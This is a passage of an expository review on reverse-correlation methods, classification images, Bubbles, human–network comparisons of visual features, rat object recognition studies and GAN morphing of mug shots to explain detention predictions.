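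If the noise is correlated, a pixel that the observer ignores can appear to matter. Suppose the observer uses only the left pixel, but the noise in the two pixels has a correlation of 0.5. The right pixel will show half the difference that the left one does. The analyst can correct this by regressing the answers on all the pixels together, which takes the correlations into account. When two properties always vary together, as colour and shape did in the red-and-round experiment, no correction can separate their effects.

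Nonlinear observers cause the most serious errors. For example, an observer might answer "2" whenever two neighbouring pixels differ sharply in brightness, no matter which is brighter. The left pixel is brighter on half of those trials and darker on the other half, so the averages cancel and the classification image is blank, even though the observer relies entirely on those two pixels. To detect the rule, the analyst has to average the product of the two pixels' noise, which will be negative on trials answered "2" and positive on trials answered "1". Such statistics are called second-order kernels, and the ordinary classification image is a first-order kernel.

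A linear observer's classification image has the same shape for both stimuli, so analysts can test for linearity by computing an image for each stimulus and comparing them. In Ahumada's early experiments with sounds, listeners weighted some frequencies differently when a tone was present than when there was only noise, which a single linear template can't explain.

Another check uses efficiency, the squared ratio of the observer's sensitivity to that of an ideal observer. Suppose the task requires only the left of the two pixels, so the ideal weights are 1 and 0. An observer's weights of 0.8 and 0.6 reduce efficiency to 0.64, and internal noise halves that to 0.32. Researchers can estimate the internal noise independently by repeating the same noisy images and counting how often the answers agree. Murray, Bennett and Sekuler, in *Classification images predict absolute efficiency*, show that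 researchers can calculate a linear observer's efficiency from the classification image. If a person's measured efficiency clearly differs from the calculated value, the template doesn't fully describe what the person does.

### Bubbles

White noise uses trials inefficiently, because most noise patterns look like nothing in particular. Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns introduced an alternative called Bubbles in 2001. An opaque mask covers a photograph except for a few soft-edged round holes at random places. A person tries to categorise what shows through, and the program adjusts the number of holes to keep the task from being trivial or impossible. For each location, the analyst compares how often people were correct when it was visible and when it was hidden. The next section describes the use of this task with rats.

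The resulting map shows where the useful information lies, but not which features the observer used there. If the map highlights the eyes, people might be using their colour, their shape or the distance between them. The mask may also change people's strategy, since they can't use an object's overall outline when they see only fragments of it.

Maps of single locations can also fail to show how features combine. In the following example, each of two patches is visible on a random half of the trials. One observer needs to see at least one patch, and the other needs to see both. Each observer guesses when they don't see what they need.

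| Visible | Correct, if either patch is enough | Correct, if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Both patches | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Left only | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Right only | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Seeing the left patch raises the first observer's accuracy from 0.75 to 1.00 on average, and the second observer's from 0.50 to 0.75. The gain is 0.25 for both observers and both patches, so the two maps of gains are identical. To tell these observers apart, the analyst has to look at pairs of locations, which takes many more trials.

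### White noise shown to networks

Trials are very easy to collect when the chooser is a network. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) gave a small convolutional network a million images of pure noise. The network had learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, with 99.2 per cent accuracy. It labelled most of the noise images as an 8, but when Borji and Lin averaged the images that received each label, the averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as those digits.

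They then used the averages as templates, giving each real digit the label of the template that matched it best. This was correct 25.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The averages therefore contain only a very small part of what the network uses.

Borji and Lin suggest that the network may extract features the way people do, because its averages look like digits and those of some other classifiers don't. The results for logistic regression, a linear classifier, make this doubtful. Its averages didn't look like digits, but they classified 47.6 per cent of real digits correctly. Its actual weights, which can be read off directly, scored 83.8 per cent. So how an average looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it reveals about the classifier.

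The method worked less well on photographs. For networks trained on ImageNet, Borji and Lin used noise made from components of small photographs. The best templates classified 0.18 per cent of images correctly, where chance is 0.1 per cent. The network they came from never gave 564 of the 1,000 labels to any of the million noise images. The noise images were also much smaller than the photographs the networks had trained on, and a bigger experiment might do better. But a strongly nonlinear network may respond to noise in ways that have little to do with how it treats photographs.

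Adding structure to the noise gives clearer averages. When Borji and Lin generated noise with a network briefly trained on digits, about 100 images were enough to produce recognisable averages. But if the noise already contains faint digits, some of the digit-like structure in the average comes from the noise rather than the classifier.

### Comparing people's templates with a network's

Researchers can run the same reverse correlation experiment on people and networks. In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) started with a face midway between the average man and the average woman. They added random mixtures of 4,092 wave patterns, from coarse to fine, to create noisy versions of this face. Sixteen people each classified 1,000 noisy faces as male or female. VGG-Face, a network trained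 to identify individual people and then retrained to label gender, classified 20,000.

The two classification images correlated at 0.73. The correlation was high for the coarsest patterns (0.87) and low for the finest (0.11). Only 12 of the 4,092 patterns had a significant effect on people's answers, so the fine part of the human image may be mostly chance variation. That could make the correlation low even if people and the network use the same fine detail.

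AlexNet, trained to recognise objects and then retrained to classify gender, labelled ordinary faces with 89.3 per cent accuracy, but its classification image was unrelated to people's (correlation −0.04). Song and colleagues conclude that it relied on completely different information. But when they used each classification image as a template to sort 26,902 real faces, the templates from people and from VGG-Face separated men from women well, while AlexNet's separated them weakly and in the wrong direction. AlexNet's template therefore can't explain its accuracy. The network may combine pixels nonlinearly, or use features that noisy versions of one face never contain. The low correlation with people is therefore little evidence of which features AlexNet uses on real faces.

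Song and colleagues attribute the difference to training on identification, since a network with the same architecture as VGG-Face but trained on objects also differed from people. However, VGG-Face was trained on over two million pictures of faces. A network trained on the same pictures for another task would help show whether the task or the pictures caused the difference.

### Agreement that stops at the simpler statistics

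A classification image captures only the linear part of behaviour, so two systems can have matching classification images and still work differently. They can also have the same overall accuracy but different classification images. Neri (2022), in *Deep networks may capture biological behavior*, compared people and networks at each of these levels, using a task simple enough that one might expect networks to pass. A bright bar appears at one of two places in visual noise, and the observer says where.

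*Machine learning*, a page by Neri's laboratory, describes the results for LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits. Across many combinations of contrast and noise strength, the network's sensitivity rose and fell like people's, but its classification images changed differently from theirs, and the mismatch was greater for the second-order kernels. Other popular networks and similar tasks gave comparable results, and pretraining the networks on other images didn't help.

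When Neri trained the networks to copy the responses of a surrogate, a small circuit built to behave like a person, they reproduced the human pattern, including its finer statistics. So the earlier failure came from what the networks had learned, not from a lack of capacity. This is mildly encouraging for a study that fits a network to choices, because responses to random noise seem to constrain the fit in ways that correct answers don't. But people can't supply as many responses as this training needed from the surrogate.

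Second-order kernels matter for people too. Neri (2015) argues in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* that a linear template followed by a simple nonlinear step doesn't account for even basic human vision. If so, a study that compares only classification images will miss part of what people do, however many trials it collects.

### Random faces in place of random pixels

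Daube and colleagues avoided much of the inefficiency of pixel noise by varying faces instead. Their program generates realistic faces from a 3D shape, defined by 4,735 points, and a surface colouring (texture). Every random sample looks like a person, and the researchers know its exact shape and texture.

The 14 participants all worked at the same institute and judged, from memory, how much random faces resembled four of their colleagues. On each trial they saw six faces, picked the one most like a given colleague, and rated the likeness from 1 to 6. Each participant completed 1,800 trials per colleague, or 7,200 in total, over several days. The random faces matched the colleague in sex, age and ethnicity, so participants couldn't rely on those.

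Five networks with the same basic architecture, trained on millions of generated faces, provided the features for predicting the ratings. They differed in what they had learned to do:

| Network | Training task |
|---|---|
| Triplet | Give pictures of the same person similar activations |
| ClassID | Name 2,004 people, including the four colleagues |
| ClassMulti | Name the person and classify six other properties, such as pose and lighting |
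| Autoencoder | Compress a picture into 512 numbers and rebuild it |
| View-invariant autoencoder | Do the same, but rebuild the face as seen from the front |

For each person and colleague, Daube et al. fitted a linear readout to predict the ratings from a network's most compressed layer. As a baseline, they also fitted a readout to 512 principal components of the pixels, without a network. Two further readouts used each face's true shape and texture.

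Shape predicted the ratings but texture didn't. Of the five networks, the view-invariant autoencoder predicted them best, about as well as the true shape did. The ordinary autoencoder was close behind, and the other three did worse. Other people's ratings predicted a participant's behaviour less well than the models did, so people differed consistently in what they thought a colleague looked like.

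### Do the network and the person respond to the same shape?

A network and the true shape can predict ratings equally well for different reasons. Suppose each correctly predicts whether a rating is high or low on 80 of 100 trials. If both are wrong on the same 20 trials, they may be capturing the same information. If they are never wrong on the same trial, their predictions agree on only 60 trials, and at least some of the information they capture must differ.

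Daube and colleagues measured this overlap with redundancy, an information-theoretic measure of the information about a person's ratings that the network's predictions and the shape-based predictions both provide on the same trials. Networks that predicted the ratings better also had higher redundancy with shape. Adding the true shape to the autoencoders' activations didn't improve the predictions, which suggests that the activations already contained the useful shape information.

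The researchers also reconstructed each person's template of each colleague. They related the position of every point on the face to the ratings, then exaggerated the resulting pattern until the likeness was strongest. They applied the same procedure to the fitted models, which chose one face from every six and rated it. The view-invariant autoencoder's templates differed least from people's, on average. People's templates were closer to the colleagues' real faces than any network's.

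This comparison is less independent than it looks, because each model had been fitted to the person's ratings of the same random faces. A model that predicts those ratings well should yield a similar template almost automatically. The comparison shows which shapes the prediction depends on, but adds little evidence that the model would respond like a person to other faces.

### The near tie with the pixel baseline

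The pixel baseline came surprisingly close to the best networks. The ordinary autoencoder beat it only narrowly, with a probability of about 0.86 that the autoencoder was really better. The baseline's redundancy with shape was also high. This shows that human-like features required hardly any training, which the autoencoder's results alone would not have revealed. The baseline's components retained over 99 per cent of the variation in a set of face images. When every face looks straight ahead, a change of shape alters the same pixels in much the same way each time, so a linear readout can pick out shape directly from the image.

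To separate the models, Daube et al. showed new faces to 12 other people. The faces were versions of the four colleagues seen from the front, turned 30 degrees to either side, aged to 80, or changed to the opposite sex. In half of them, the program exaggerated the shape features that the first experiment had identified as important, and in the other half it exaggerated the rest. People identified the colleagues more often when the important features were stronger, so changing the images directly confirmed the reverse-correlation result.

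The view-invariant autoencoder matched people's accuracy best overall. The pixel baseline was slightly better than either autoencoder on aged faces but failed on turned ones. This is expected, since turning a head moves the nose and eyes to different pixels, and the readout had been fitted only to frontal views. The view-invariant autoencoder had been trained to undo such turns. These tests therefore rule out the pixel baseline as a model of how people recognise faces from different angles. They don't show that it used the wrong features on frontal faces, where it and people may respond to the same shapes by different mechanisms.

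### Is the causal wording earned?

Daube and colleagues write that better predictions were "caused by their increased representation of the 3D face features". Part of the causal language in the paper is justified. The program drew each face's shape at random, so if people's ratings change systematically with shape, shape affects the ratings. The same is true of a network's predictions, which depend only on the image. (The ratings cover only the face picked from each six, which complicates this slightly, because a face picked despite having the wrong nose will tend to have the right eyes.)

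The quoted claim is about why some networks predict people better than others. Nobody varied how well a network represents shape while keeping everything else the same. The five networks differed in their training task, and so in everything that training affects. Networks that represented shape well also predicted ratings well, but this is a correlation across only five models. Shape is a plausible explanation, since texture did not predict the ratings and the true shape predicted them as well as the best network did. To establish it, researchers would have to degrade the shape information in one network, leave its other information intact, and check whether the predictions get worse.

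### Asking people which regions matter

Reverse correlation needs thousands of trials for a handful of tasks, so it can't easily cover ImageNet's thousand categories. Another approach is to ask people which parts of a picture are important and compare their answers with a map of what a network is sensitive to. In the game Clicktionary, one player marks the important parts of a picture, and a second player tries to recognise the object as those parts gradually appear on their screen. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) used the resulting maps to argue that people and networks recognise objects by different strategies. Clicktionary's successor, ClickMe, replaces the second player with a network and collected maps for 196,499 images.

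In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared the ClickMe maps with maps from 84 networks. A network's map shows how much a very small change to each pixel would change the network's output. They correlated the two maps for each image and divided the result by the agreement between groups of people, which was 0.66.

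People mostly marked the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel. The regions DenseNet121 was sensitive to matched people's choices best, reaching 38 per cent of the agreement between people. Among the tested networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match tended to get worse as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy, 85.8 per cent, but a match of only 22 per cent, no better than a much simpler network with 63 per cent accuracy. The Clicktionary maps showed the same trend.

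However, people click on what they believe is important, which may not be what they use. In ClickMe, they also play with a network and may learn what helps it. A network's map shows how sensitive it is to tiny changes, which can differ from how much it relies on a whole region. The average of all the ClickMe maps mainly marks the centre of the picture, yet it matched people's individual maps better than about half of the networks did.

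*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the trend persists when the maps are reduced in size by a factor of 16. That smoothing should have removed the trend if newer networks simply had noisier maps, so fine noise alone doesn't explain it. The evidence comes from networks available in 2022, and it would be rash to assume the trend holds for the much larger ones trained since.

Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment that measured behaviour instead of beliefs. They showed 199 people pictures with 1 to 100 per cent of the important pixels visible, and gave them just over half a second to decide whether there was an animal. They then compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more of these pixels were shown. Here too, the more accurate networks were less like people. This makes the overall result more credible, but the experiment isn't fully independent of the maps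 because the important pixels again came from Clicktionary.

### Training a network to use the same regions

Fel and colleagues then trained four networks to match people's maps while learning to name objects. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty for differences between the network's map and the human map. It compares the maps at several resolutions and counts only regions of above-average importance, so the network doesn't have to match every click.

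For a vision transformer, the match with people rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent, and accuracy improved by 4 percentage points. The accuracy gain shows that the trend doesn't reflect a necessary trade-off between human-like maps and accurate labels. The training was designed to raise the match on ClickMe, so the results on Clicktionary, whose pictures don't overlap with ClickMe's, and the animal experiment are better evidence. In the animal experiment, the harmonised networks also behaved more like people, although nobody had trained them on that task.

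Fel and colleagues distinguish where a system finds important features from how it uses them, and the harmonizer constrains only the location. A harmonized network can be most sensitive to a dog's head, as people are, but still rely on the texture of the fur when people rely on the outline of the ears.

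## A worked case: which features rats use to tell objects apart

Rats are popular in vision research because of the genetic and molecular tools available for rodents. Their eyesight is poor, and they can resolve stripes no finer than about one cycle (a light stripe and a dark one) per degree of visual angle. Yet several laboratories have trained rats to tell objects apart and found that the rats still succeed when the objects change in size, position or viewpoint. Some researchers concluded that rats recognise shapes much as primates do. Others suspected that the rats relied on simpler cues, such as overall brightness or a bright patch in one part of the screen.

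Accuracy alone doesn't show which features a rat uses. A rat that is right on 75 per cent of trials might recognise the shape but guess on half the trials because its attention wanders. It could also get that score by always picking the darker object, if the darker object is correct in three quarters of the pairs. Success with new views of an object is better evidence that the rat uses shape only if simple cues such as brightness fail on those views, as researchers had mostly assumed they do.

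### How much processing the tasks need

*Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats* (Vinken and Op de Beeck, 2021) tested this assumption on three experiments. In the first, six rats learned to tell two computer-drawn objects apart in 14 combinations of size and rotation, then saw 40 new combinations. In the second, six rats distinguished a three-lobed object, the tripod, from 11 others. In the third, five rats swam towards one of two videos. The correct video always showed a rat, and the other showed different moving objects or a scrambled version of a rat video. The experimenters then tested these rats on new videos.

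Vinken and Op de Beeck gave the same images to AlexNet, VGG16 and, for the videos, a third network that also processes motion. All three networks begin with convolutional layers, in which each unit responds to a limited part of the image, and end with three fully connected layers, in which each unit combines the whole output of the previous layer. For every layer, the researchers trained a separate linear classifier on the images the rats had trained on, then tested it on new images. Such a classifier can only compute a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so if it does as well as the rats, the task requires no processing beyond that layer.

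The researchers also trained a classifier directly on the pixels. In the two-object experiment, it was right on 93 per cent of the training images and 89 per cent of the new ones. The rats may still have used shape, but their success with new views doesn't show that they did, because a weighted sum of brightness values can do nearly as well.

The videos were harder to classify. When the wrong video showed other moving objects, the pixel classifier got 66 per cent of the new pairs right, and classifiers on the networks' first layers performed at chance. AlexNet matched the rats only from its fourth convolutional layer, and the other two networks did so at similar depths. Untrained networks with random weights never matched the rats on these videos, although they did well on the two objects. Matching the rats on these videos therefore seems to require features learned in training, not just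 several layers of processing.

None of the three tasks required the fully connected layers, which in other studies best matched people's judgments of shape similarity. Vinken and Op de Beeck conclude that low- to mid-level features are enough to explain what rats have done so far. This is a minimum, since the rats could have used more abstract features than the tasks required. Harder tasks might also reveal abilities that these did not.

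We can learn more about what the rats used from their pattern of errors. Vinken and Op de Beeck fitted a regression from each layer's activations to the rats' accuracy on each training image, then used it to predict their accuracy on new images. In the two-object experiment, the first convolutional layer explained 35 to 50 per cent of the variance and later ones over 80 per cent. So pixels are enough to solve the task, but the later layers predict the rats' mistakes better. However, the rats did best on the size and viewpoint most common in training, so a layer could partly predict their accuracy just by carrying information about size and rotation.

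### Two meanings of a complex strategy

Djurdjevic, Ansuini and colleagues (2018) originally drew a different conclusion from the tripod experiment in *Accuracy of Rats in Discriminating Visual Objects Is Explained by the Complexity*. Three of their six rats did well even on the objects most like the tripod, while the other three often mistook a T shape for it. To find out why, the researchers mapped the regions that influenced each rat's choices, using reverse correlation with randomly altered tripods.

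For all six rats, brightness where the tripod has lobes counted towards "tripod", and brightness between the lobes counted against it. For the three better rats, brightness in a small region exactly where the two top lobes meet also counted against "tripod", which helped them reject the T.

Djurdjevic and colleagues then used each rat's map as a template to predict how well that rat would tell the 11 other objects from the tripod. The predictions correlated with the rats' performance at 0.67, although none of these objects had been used to make the maps. For five of the six rats, its own map also predicted its choices on held-out tripods better than any other rat's map did, so the rats differed consistently in the regions they used.

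The researchers concluded that the better rats used a more complex strategy. But Vinken and Op de Beeck found that the first convolutional layer already explained about 85 per cent of the variance in accuracy for both better and worse rats, with different weights for each group, so the better rats needn't have processed the images more deeply. Both conclusions can be true, because a rat can take more regions into account without needing more stages of processing. Even a template with ten regions is a weighted sum of pixels. The 85 per cent figure may be too high, because the data covered only 12 objects and each test held out only one image. For four of the objects, the fit had therefore already included the same object at other sizes.

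One of Djurdjevic and colleagues' results does need more than a single weighted sum to explain it. When they replaced the filled tripods with outlines, the rats answered "tripod" just as often as before. The template predicted far fewer "tripod" answers, because an outline has much less bright area. So a change in overall brightness had little effect on the rats' choices in this task. The researchers suggest that rats compare an image with many similar templates at different sizes and positions. The re-analysis didn't include the outlines, so it doesn't show whether an early network layer would predict these responses too.

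### Rats and people on the same images

Vinken and Op de Beeck recommended using networks to choose images before an experiment begins. They did this with colleagues in a later study, *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans* (Schnell, Leemans et al., 2023). Each object was a concave or convex body with three spheres attached, either in a horizontal row or along a diagonal. Eleven rats learned to touch the concave object with the horizontal row and avoid the convex one with the diagonal, in a total of 1,115 daily sessions. Forty-five people did the same task online.

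The convex object was brighter, so a rat could have earned rewards by touching the darker one. In the 25 training pairs with small changes of size, rotation or lighting, the brighter the wrong object was compared with the right one, the better the rats did (a correlation of 0.59, ignoring the sign). But they scored at least 69 per cent on every pair, even when the brightness difference disappeared or reversed. Brightness can't have been their only cue, although they had received feedback on these pairs and might have learned the exceptions.

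In the tests, the rats received a reward on a random 80 per cent of trials with new pairs, whatever they chose, so they couldn't learn the answers. Seven tests varied rotation, size, position and lighting. For the last two tests, Schnell and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 13 layers of AlexNet, using the rats' training images. They then searched 10,000 random pairs for ones where the first three layers and the last three gave different results. Rats were right 64.8 per cent of the time on pairs that favoured the early layers and 56.5 per cent on pairs that favoured the late ones. People did better on the late-layer pairs.

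The researchers also compared accuracy on all 287 test pairs with each layer's classification score, which measures how clearly the layer's classifier separates the two objects. Rats' accuracy correlated best with the scores of the late convolutional layers, while people's correlated best with those of the fully connected layers. This fits the idea that rats use simpler features, but the correlations are small.

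To judge the size of these correlations, we need to know how repeatable the accuracies are. Schnell and colleagues compared two halves of the data and estimated a reliability of 0.58 for rats and 0.63 for people. If they repeated the whole rat experiment, the new accuracies should therefore correlate with the original ones at about 0.58. About 58 per cent of the variance between pairs is repeatable and the rest is noise, so a perfect model would correlate with the rats' accuracies at about √0.58, or 0.76. Dividing a predictor's squared correlation by the reliability gives the share of repeatable variance it explains.

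| Predictor of accuracy | Correlation, rats | Share of repeatable variance, rats | Correlation, people | Share of repeatable variance, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.39 | 26% | −0.12 | 2% |
| Pixel similarity to the training pair | 0.34 | 20% | 0.12 | 2% |
| All 13 layers together | 0.32 | 17% | 0.50 | 40% |

Brightness alone predicts rats' accuracy better than all 13 layers together, even though having more predictors gives the layers an advantage. A regression on 13 random predictors would explain about 4.5 per cent of the total variance by chance, and the regression on the layers explained only 10 per cent. The layers' activations surely contain information about brightness, but the regression used only the classification scores, and the classifiers evidently didn't weight brightness as the rats did.

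Rats and people also found different pairs difficult. Their accuracies correlated at only 0.18, although the data were reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.60. Because this comparison doesn't depend on AlexNet, it is stronger evidence than the match with particular layers that the two species use different strategies.

### What the reviewers questioned

The reviewers took the low correlations as a sign that AlexNet might be a poor model of rat vision. Schnell and colleagues replied that they had to choose a network before collecting data, because they used it to select the images. They picked AlexNet because many vision studies had used it, and they weren't looking for the best model of rat vision. This is a good defence of the experiment's design, but anyone can repeat the correlations with another network, and the researchers published their data partly for that purpose.

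Another objection was that people might have done better because they see more sharply. The researchers had tried to remove this advantage by showing people each pair for only three frames, away from the centre of vision, and then covering it with a noise mask. An earlier study had found that people's acuity under these conditions isn't significantly better than that reported for rats. The journal's editors were still unsure how much of the difference between the species comes from rats' poorer eyesight.

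Reviewers also asked which features the rats had used, since "low-level" covers many possibilities. The researchers hadn't investigated this, so they added the analyses of brightness and pixel similarity. One reviewer wondered whether some simple property also differed between the early-layer and late-layer pairs, and the researchers referred to the figure showing the images but didn't report a measurement. If the early-layer pairs preserved the brightness difference from training more often, brightness could explain the rats' better performance on them.

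### Which parts of the object matter

Unlike a layer comparison, Bubbles can show which parts of an object a rat uses. The method presents the object through randomly placed holes in a mask. Alemi Neissi, Rosselli and Zoccolan (2013), in *Multifeatural shape processing in rats engaged in invariant visual object recognition*, applied it to the tripod and an object with one large lobe above two small ones. According to a 2015 review, *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats*, they made separate masks for each view they tested to map the important regions in each. The rats mostly used the tips of the tripod's lobes and the middle of the other object's large lobe.

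In *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition*, Rosselli, Alemi and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with two objects that looked more alike, each with a large body and three small lobes in similar places. Only three of the six rats learned the task. The researchers collected at least 3,000 masked trials for each view they mapped.

The researchers used the maps to test whether the rats watched a fixed patch of the screen. If so, the important regions for two views of an object should overlap most in their original screen positions. If the rats followed a part of the object instead, the regions should overlap most after the researchers shift and resize one view to line up with the other. Lining up the views gave the larger overlap in about 92 per cent of comparisons for the dissimilar objects and 62 per cent for the similar ones.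 The rats therefore seem to have followed parts of the objects, but less consistently when the objects were alike.

Much of the evidence for a stable strategy comes from the tripod. After the views were lined up, the overlap was significantly greater than chance in 79 per cent of the tripod's comparisons, but in only 24 to 37 per cent for each of the other three objects. One of those three was the object the rats had learned to distinguish from the tripod, so the similarity of the pair can't fully explain the difference. Large regions also overlap more by chance, so significance is harder to reach for an object with one big lobe.

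With the similar objects, the important regions were smaller, more scattered and less consistent between rats. When the middle of one object was visible, one rat was more likely to recognise it and another was less likely to. If a model were fitted to the pooled choices of these two rats, the opposite effects could cancel, making it look as if neither rat used the region.

Both studies compared the rats' maps with those of a simulated ideal observer to see whether the rats had used the most informative regions. This program stored a picture of every view, blurred each masked image to the limit of a rat's eyesight, and matched it to the closest stored picture. For the tripod, 29 of 34 maps from individual rats correlated significantly with the program's, but only 13 of 34 did for the other object in that pair. For the two similar objects, 17 of 20 maps correlated significantly for one and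 7 of 20 for the other.

Alemi Neissi and colleagues take the overlap as evidence that rats use shape efficiently. But the ideal observer only compares pixels, and the maps show only which regions a rat used. The rat might have noticed the curve of a lobe's tip, or only that one area was lighter than the one next to it.

Schnell and colleagues favour the second possibility for their own task. They suggest that rats use contrast features, which are differences in brightness between neighbouring areas. *The importance of contrast features in rat vision* (2023) gives a reason to expect this: poor eyesight removes fine detail but leaves large light and dark areas visible. The maps and the match with convolutional layers are both compatible with this explanation, but neither tests it directly.

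### Checking brightness and eyesight first

A match with a network layer suggests how much processing a choice involves, but it doesn't identify a single feature, because each convolutional layer contains many. Which layer matches also depends on the size of the images. When Vinken and Op de Beeck shrank the images so that units in early layers covered about as much of the visual field as neurons in the rat's primary visual cortex, their overall conclusions held, but matching the rats on the videos required a higher layer. A claim such as "rats use layer 4 features" therefore means little without the image size.

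Before fitting a network, researchers should check how well brightness and pixel similarity predict the choices. If either predicts them about as well as the network does, the network's success is weak evidence that the animal uses more complex features. It is better still to remove simple cues when designing the images. *Neural discriminability in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* describes six white shapes with equal numbers of white pixels, so total brightness couldn't distinguish them. Researchers can also remove a cue after training and test the animal again. In the video experiment, they equalised the average brightness of the lower half of some videos and slowed others to a quarter of their speed. The rats' success didn't depend on either cue, although local brightness explained some of the variation between videos.

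Eyesight needs a similar check, which can start with rough arithmetic. Rats in Schnell and colleagues' apparatus probably decided about 12.5 centimetres from the screen, where the 10-centimetre response window spans about 44 degrees. At an acuity of one cycle per degree, a rat could resolve up to 44 cycles across the window. The images were 100 pixels wide, so they could contain at most 50 cycles, and if they filled the window, a rat would lose little of the finest detail. But near the limit of acuity only very strong contrasts are visible, and a rat deciding from farther away would see less detail. So it is worth blurring the images to the animal's resolution before giving them to any model, as Rosselli and colleagues did for their ideal observer.

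If brightness, pixel similarity and eyesight don't explain the choices, the researcher can test a specific feature on the rats. To test the contrast hypothesis, they could swap an object's light and dark areas while keeping its outline and total brightness the same. Rats that compare the brightness of neighbouring areas should then often choose differently, while rats that go by the outline should choose as before.

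## Generating altered images to name the features behind a choice

Swapping an object's light and dark areas, as suggested for the rats, tests a feature researchers have already thought of. When they have no candidate feature, they can have a computer alter images until the choice changes, then look at what it altered.

The procedure requires a program that generates realistic images and a way to score them, which can be the chooser itself or a model that predicts its choices. The program changes an image step by step to make it more or less likely to be chosen. People or a language model compare the versions and name the differences. The researchers then test the names on images not used to find them.

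If a model scores the images, the alterations may change its predictions without affecting what the chooser picks. People may also name the wrong difference between the images. An altered chair might be chosen because its legs are thinner, but if it is also browner, people may say that the colour mattered.

### Predicting whom judges jail

*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) applied the procedure to American judges, who decide within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The researchers used arrests from 2017 to early 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where the sheriff's office posts mug shots online. They trained their models on 22,696 cases and reported results for 9,604 others. They left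 another 19,009 cases untouched until a journal had accepted the paper.

These records don't fully separate the judge's choice from the defendant's ability to pay. A defendant counted as released if the judge let them go without bail, or if they paid their bail within three days. Someone who couldn't pay therefore counted as detained, along with those the judge refused to release. A feature correlated with having money could predict detention even if it didn't affect the judge's decision.

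The researchers trained a convolutional network to predict detention from the mug shot's pixels alone. A second model used the charge, criminal record, age and gender, and the researchers combined the two models. They scored predictions by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen detained defendant gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen released one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the table shows the improvement over 0.5.

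| Measure | Mug shot alone | Mug shot and records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC above 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.280 | 45% |
| Share of variance explained | 0.03 | 0.11 | 27% |

The mug shot therefore captures between a quarter and a half of the predictable variation. But most of the variation is unpredictable, and the mug shot alone explains only 3 per cent of the total. A face also shows age and gender, which the records already contain, so the ratio doesn't measure what the photograph adds to them. Still, the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions from the mug shot had a detention rate 20.4 percentage points above the quarter with the lowest, compared with a difference of 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

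### Controls for what was already known

The network might only have detected effects that were already known, such as judges treating men and women differently or people reacting to a trustworthy face. To check, Ludwig and Mullainathan had online participants rate the mug shots for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists had already linked to people's reactions: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness.

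They also wanted to control for features that people recognise but can't put into words. They showed participants pairs of mug shots matched for gender, race and age, and paid them for correctly guessing which defendant had been detained. The participants were right 51.4 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

Demographics, rated traits and guesses together explained 22 per cent of the variance in the network's predictions, and gender alone explained nearly 20 per cent. The other 78 per cent could have been noise, so the researchers checked whether the predictions still helped to explain actual detention. The known factors explained 1.6 per cent of the variance in detention, the network 3.3 per cent, and both together 3.8 per cent. Adding the known factors reduced the weight on the network's prediction only from 0.70 to 0.62. The network's predictions therefore captured something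 beyond the known factors, although controlling for a trait such as trustworthiness with a noisy average of a few ratings removes only part of its influence.

### Morphing a face

A map of the pixels that most affect the prediction wouldn't have helped much. When the researchers made such a map for a network that estimates age, it highlighted almost the whole face. It also couldn't show which way a feature has to change.

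Changing the pixels directly to raise the prediction doesn't work either, because the image soon stops looking like a face. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the mug shots. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. Training improves both until the generator's images are hard to distinguish from photographs.

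The generator draws each face from a code, a list of numbers *z*. If *G*(*z*) is the face and *m* is the network's predicted probability of detention, the computer changes the code in small steps:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,\nabla_z\, m(G(z_t))$$

The gradient ∇ gives the change in the code that raises the prediction fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Subtracting the gradient lowers the prediction. After hundreds of steps, the face looks similar but has a different prediction. In one example, the faces at the two ends of the series had predicted detention rates of 13 and 41 per cent.

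A morph can also change features that the network doesn't use. Suppose the first number in the code controls both stubble and hair length, but the network's prediction depends only on stubble. Raising the prediction will then also lengthen the hair, and people who compare the faces may name hair length as a feature behind the choice. A morph also can't show a feature that the generator can't produce.

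The researchers first tried the method on age, where they knew the answer. They showed participants pairs of faces morphed to look older or younger, without saying what differed, and told them after each guess whether it was right. After ten practice pairs, participants picked the older face 97.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked what differed, 81.5 per cent of the answers mentioned age or hair colour.

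### "Well-groomed" and "heavy-faced"

The researchers had people with no part in the study name the differences, because they might have read their own ideas into the faces if they had done it themselves. They showed 54 participants 50 pairs of faces each, morphed to raise or lower predicted detention. Participants guessed which face had the higher prediction and learned the answer after each guess. They started close to chance and were right 67 per cent of the time after 30 pairs. They were still wrong on a third of the pairs, so the morphs probably changed features they never identified.

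Participants then described the differences in their own words. Three research assistants who didn't know the findings sorted the answers into categories, and a category counted only if two of them agreed on it. Nearly 40 per cent of participants mentioned how well-groomed the defendant looked.

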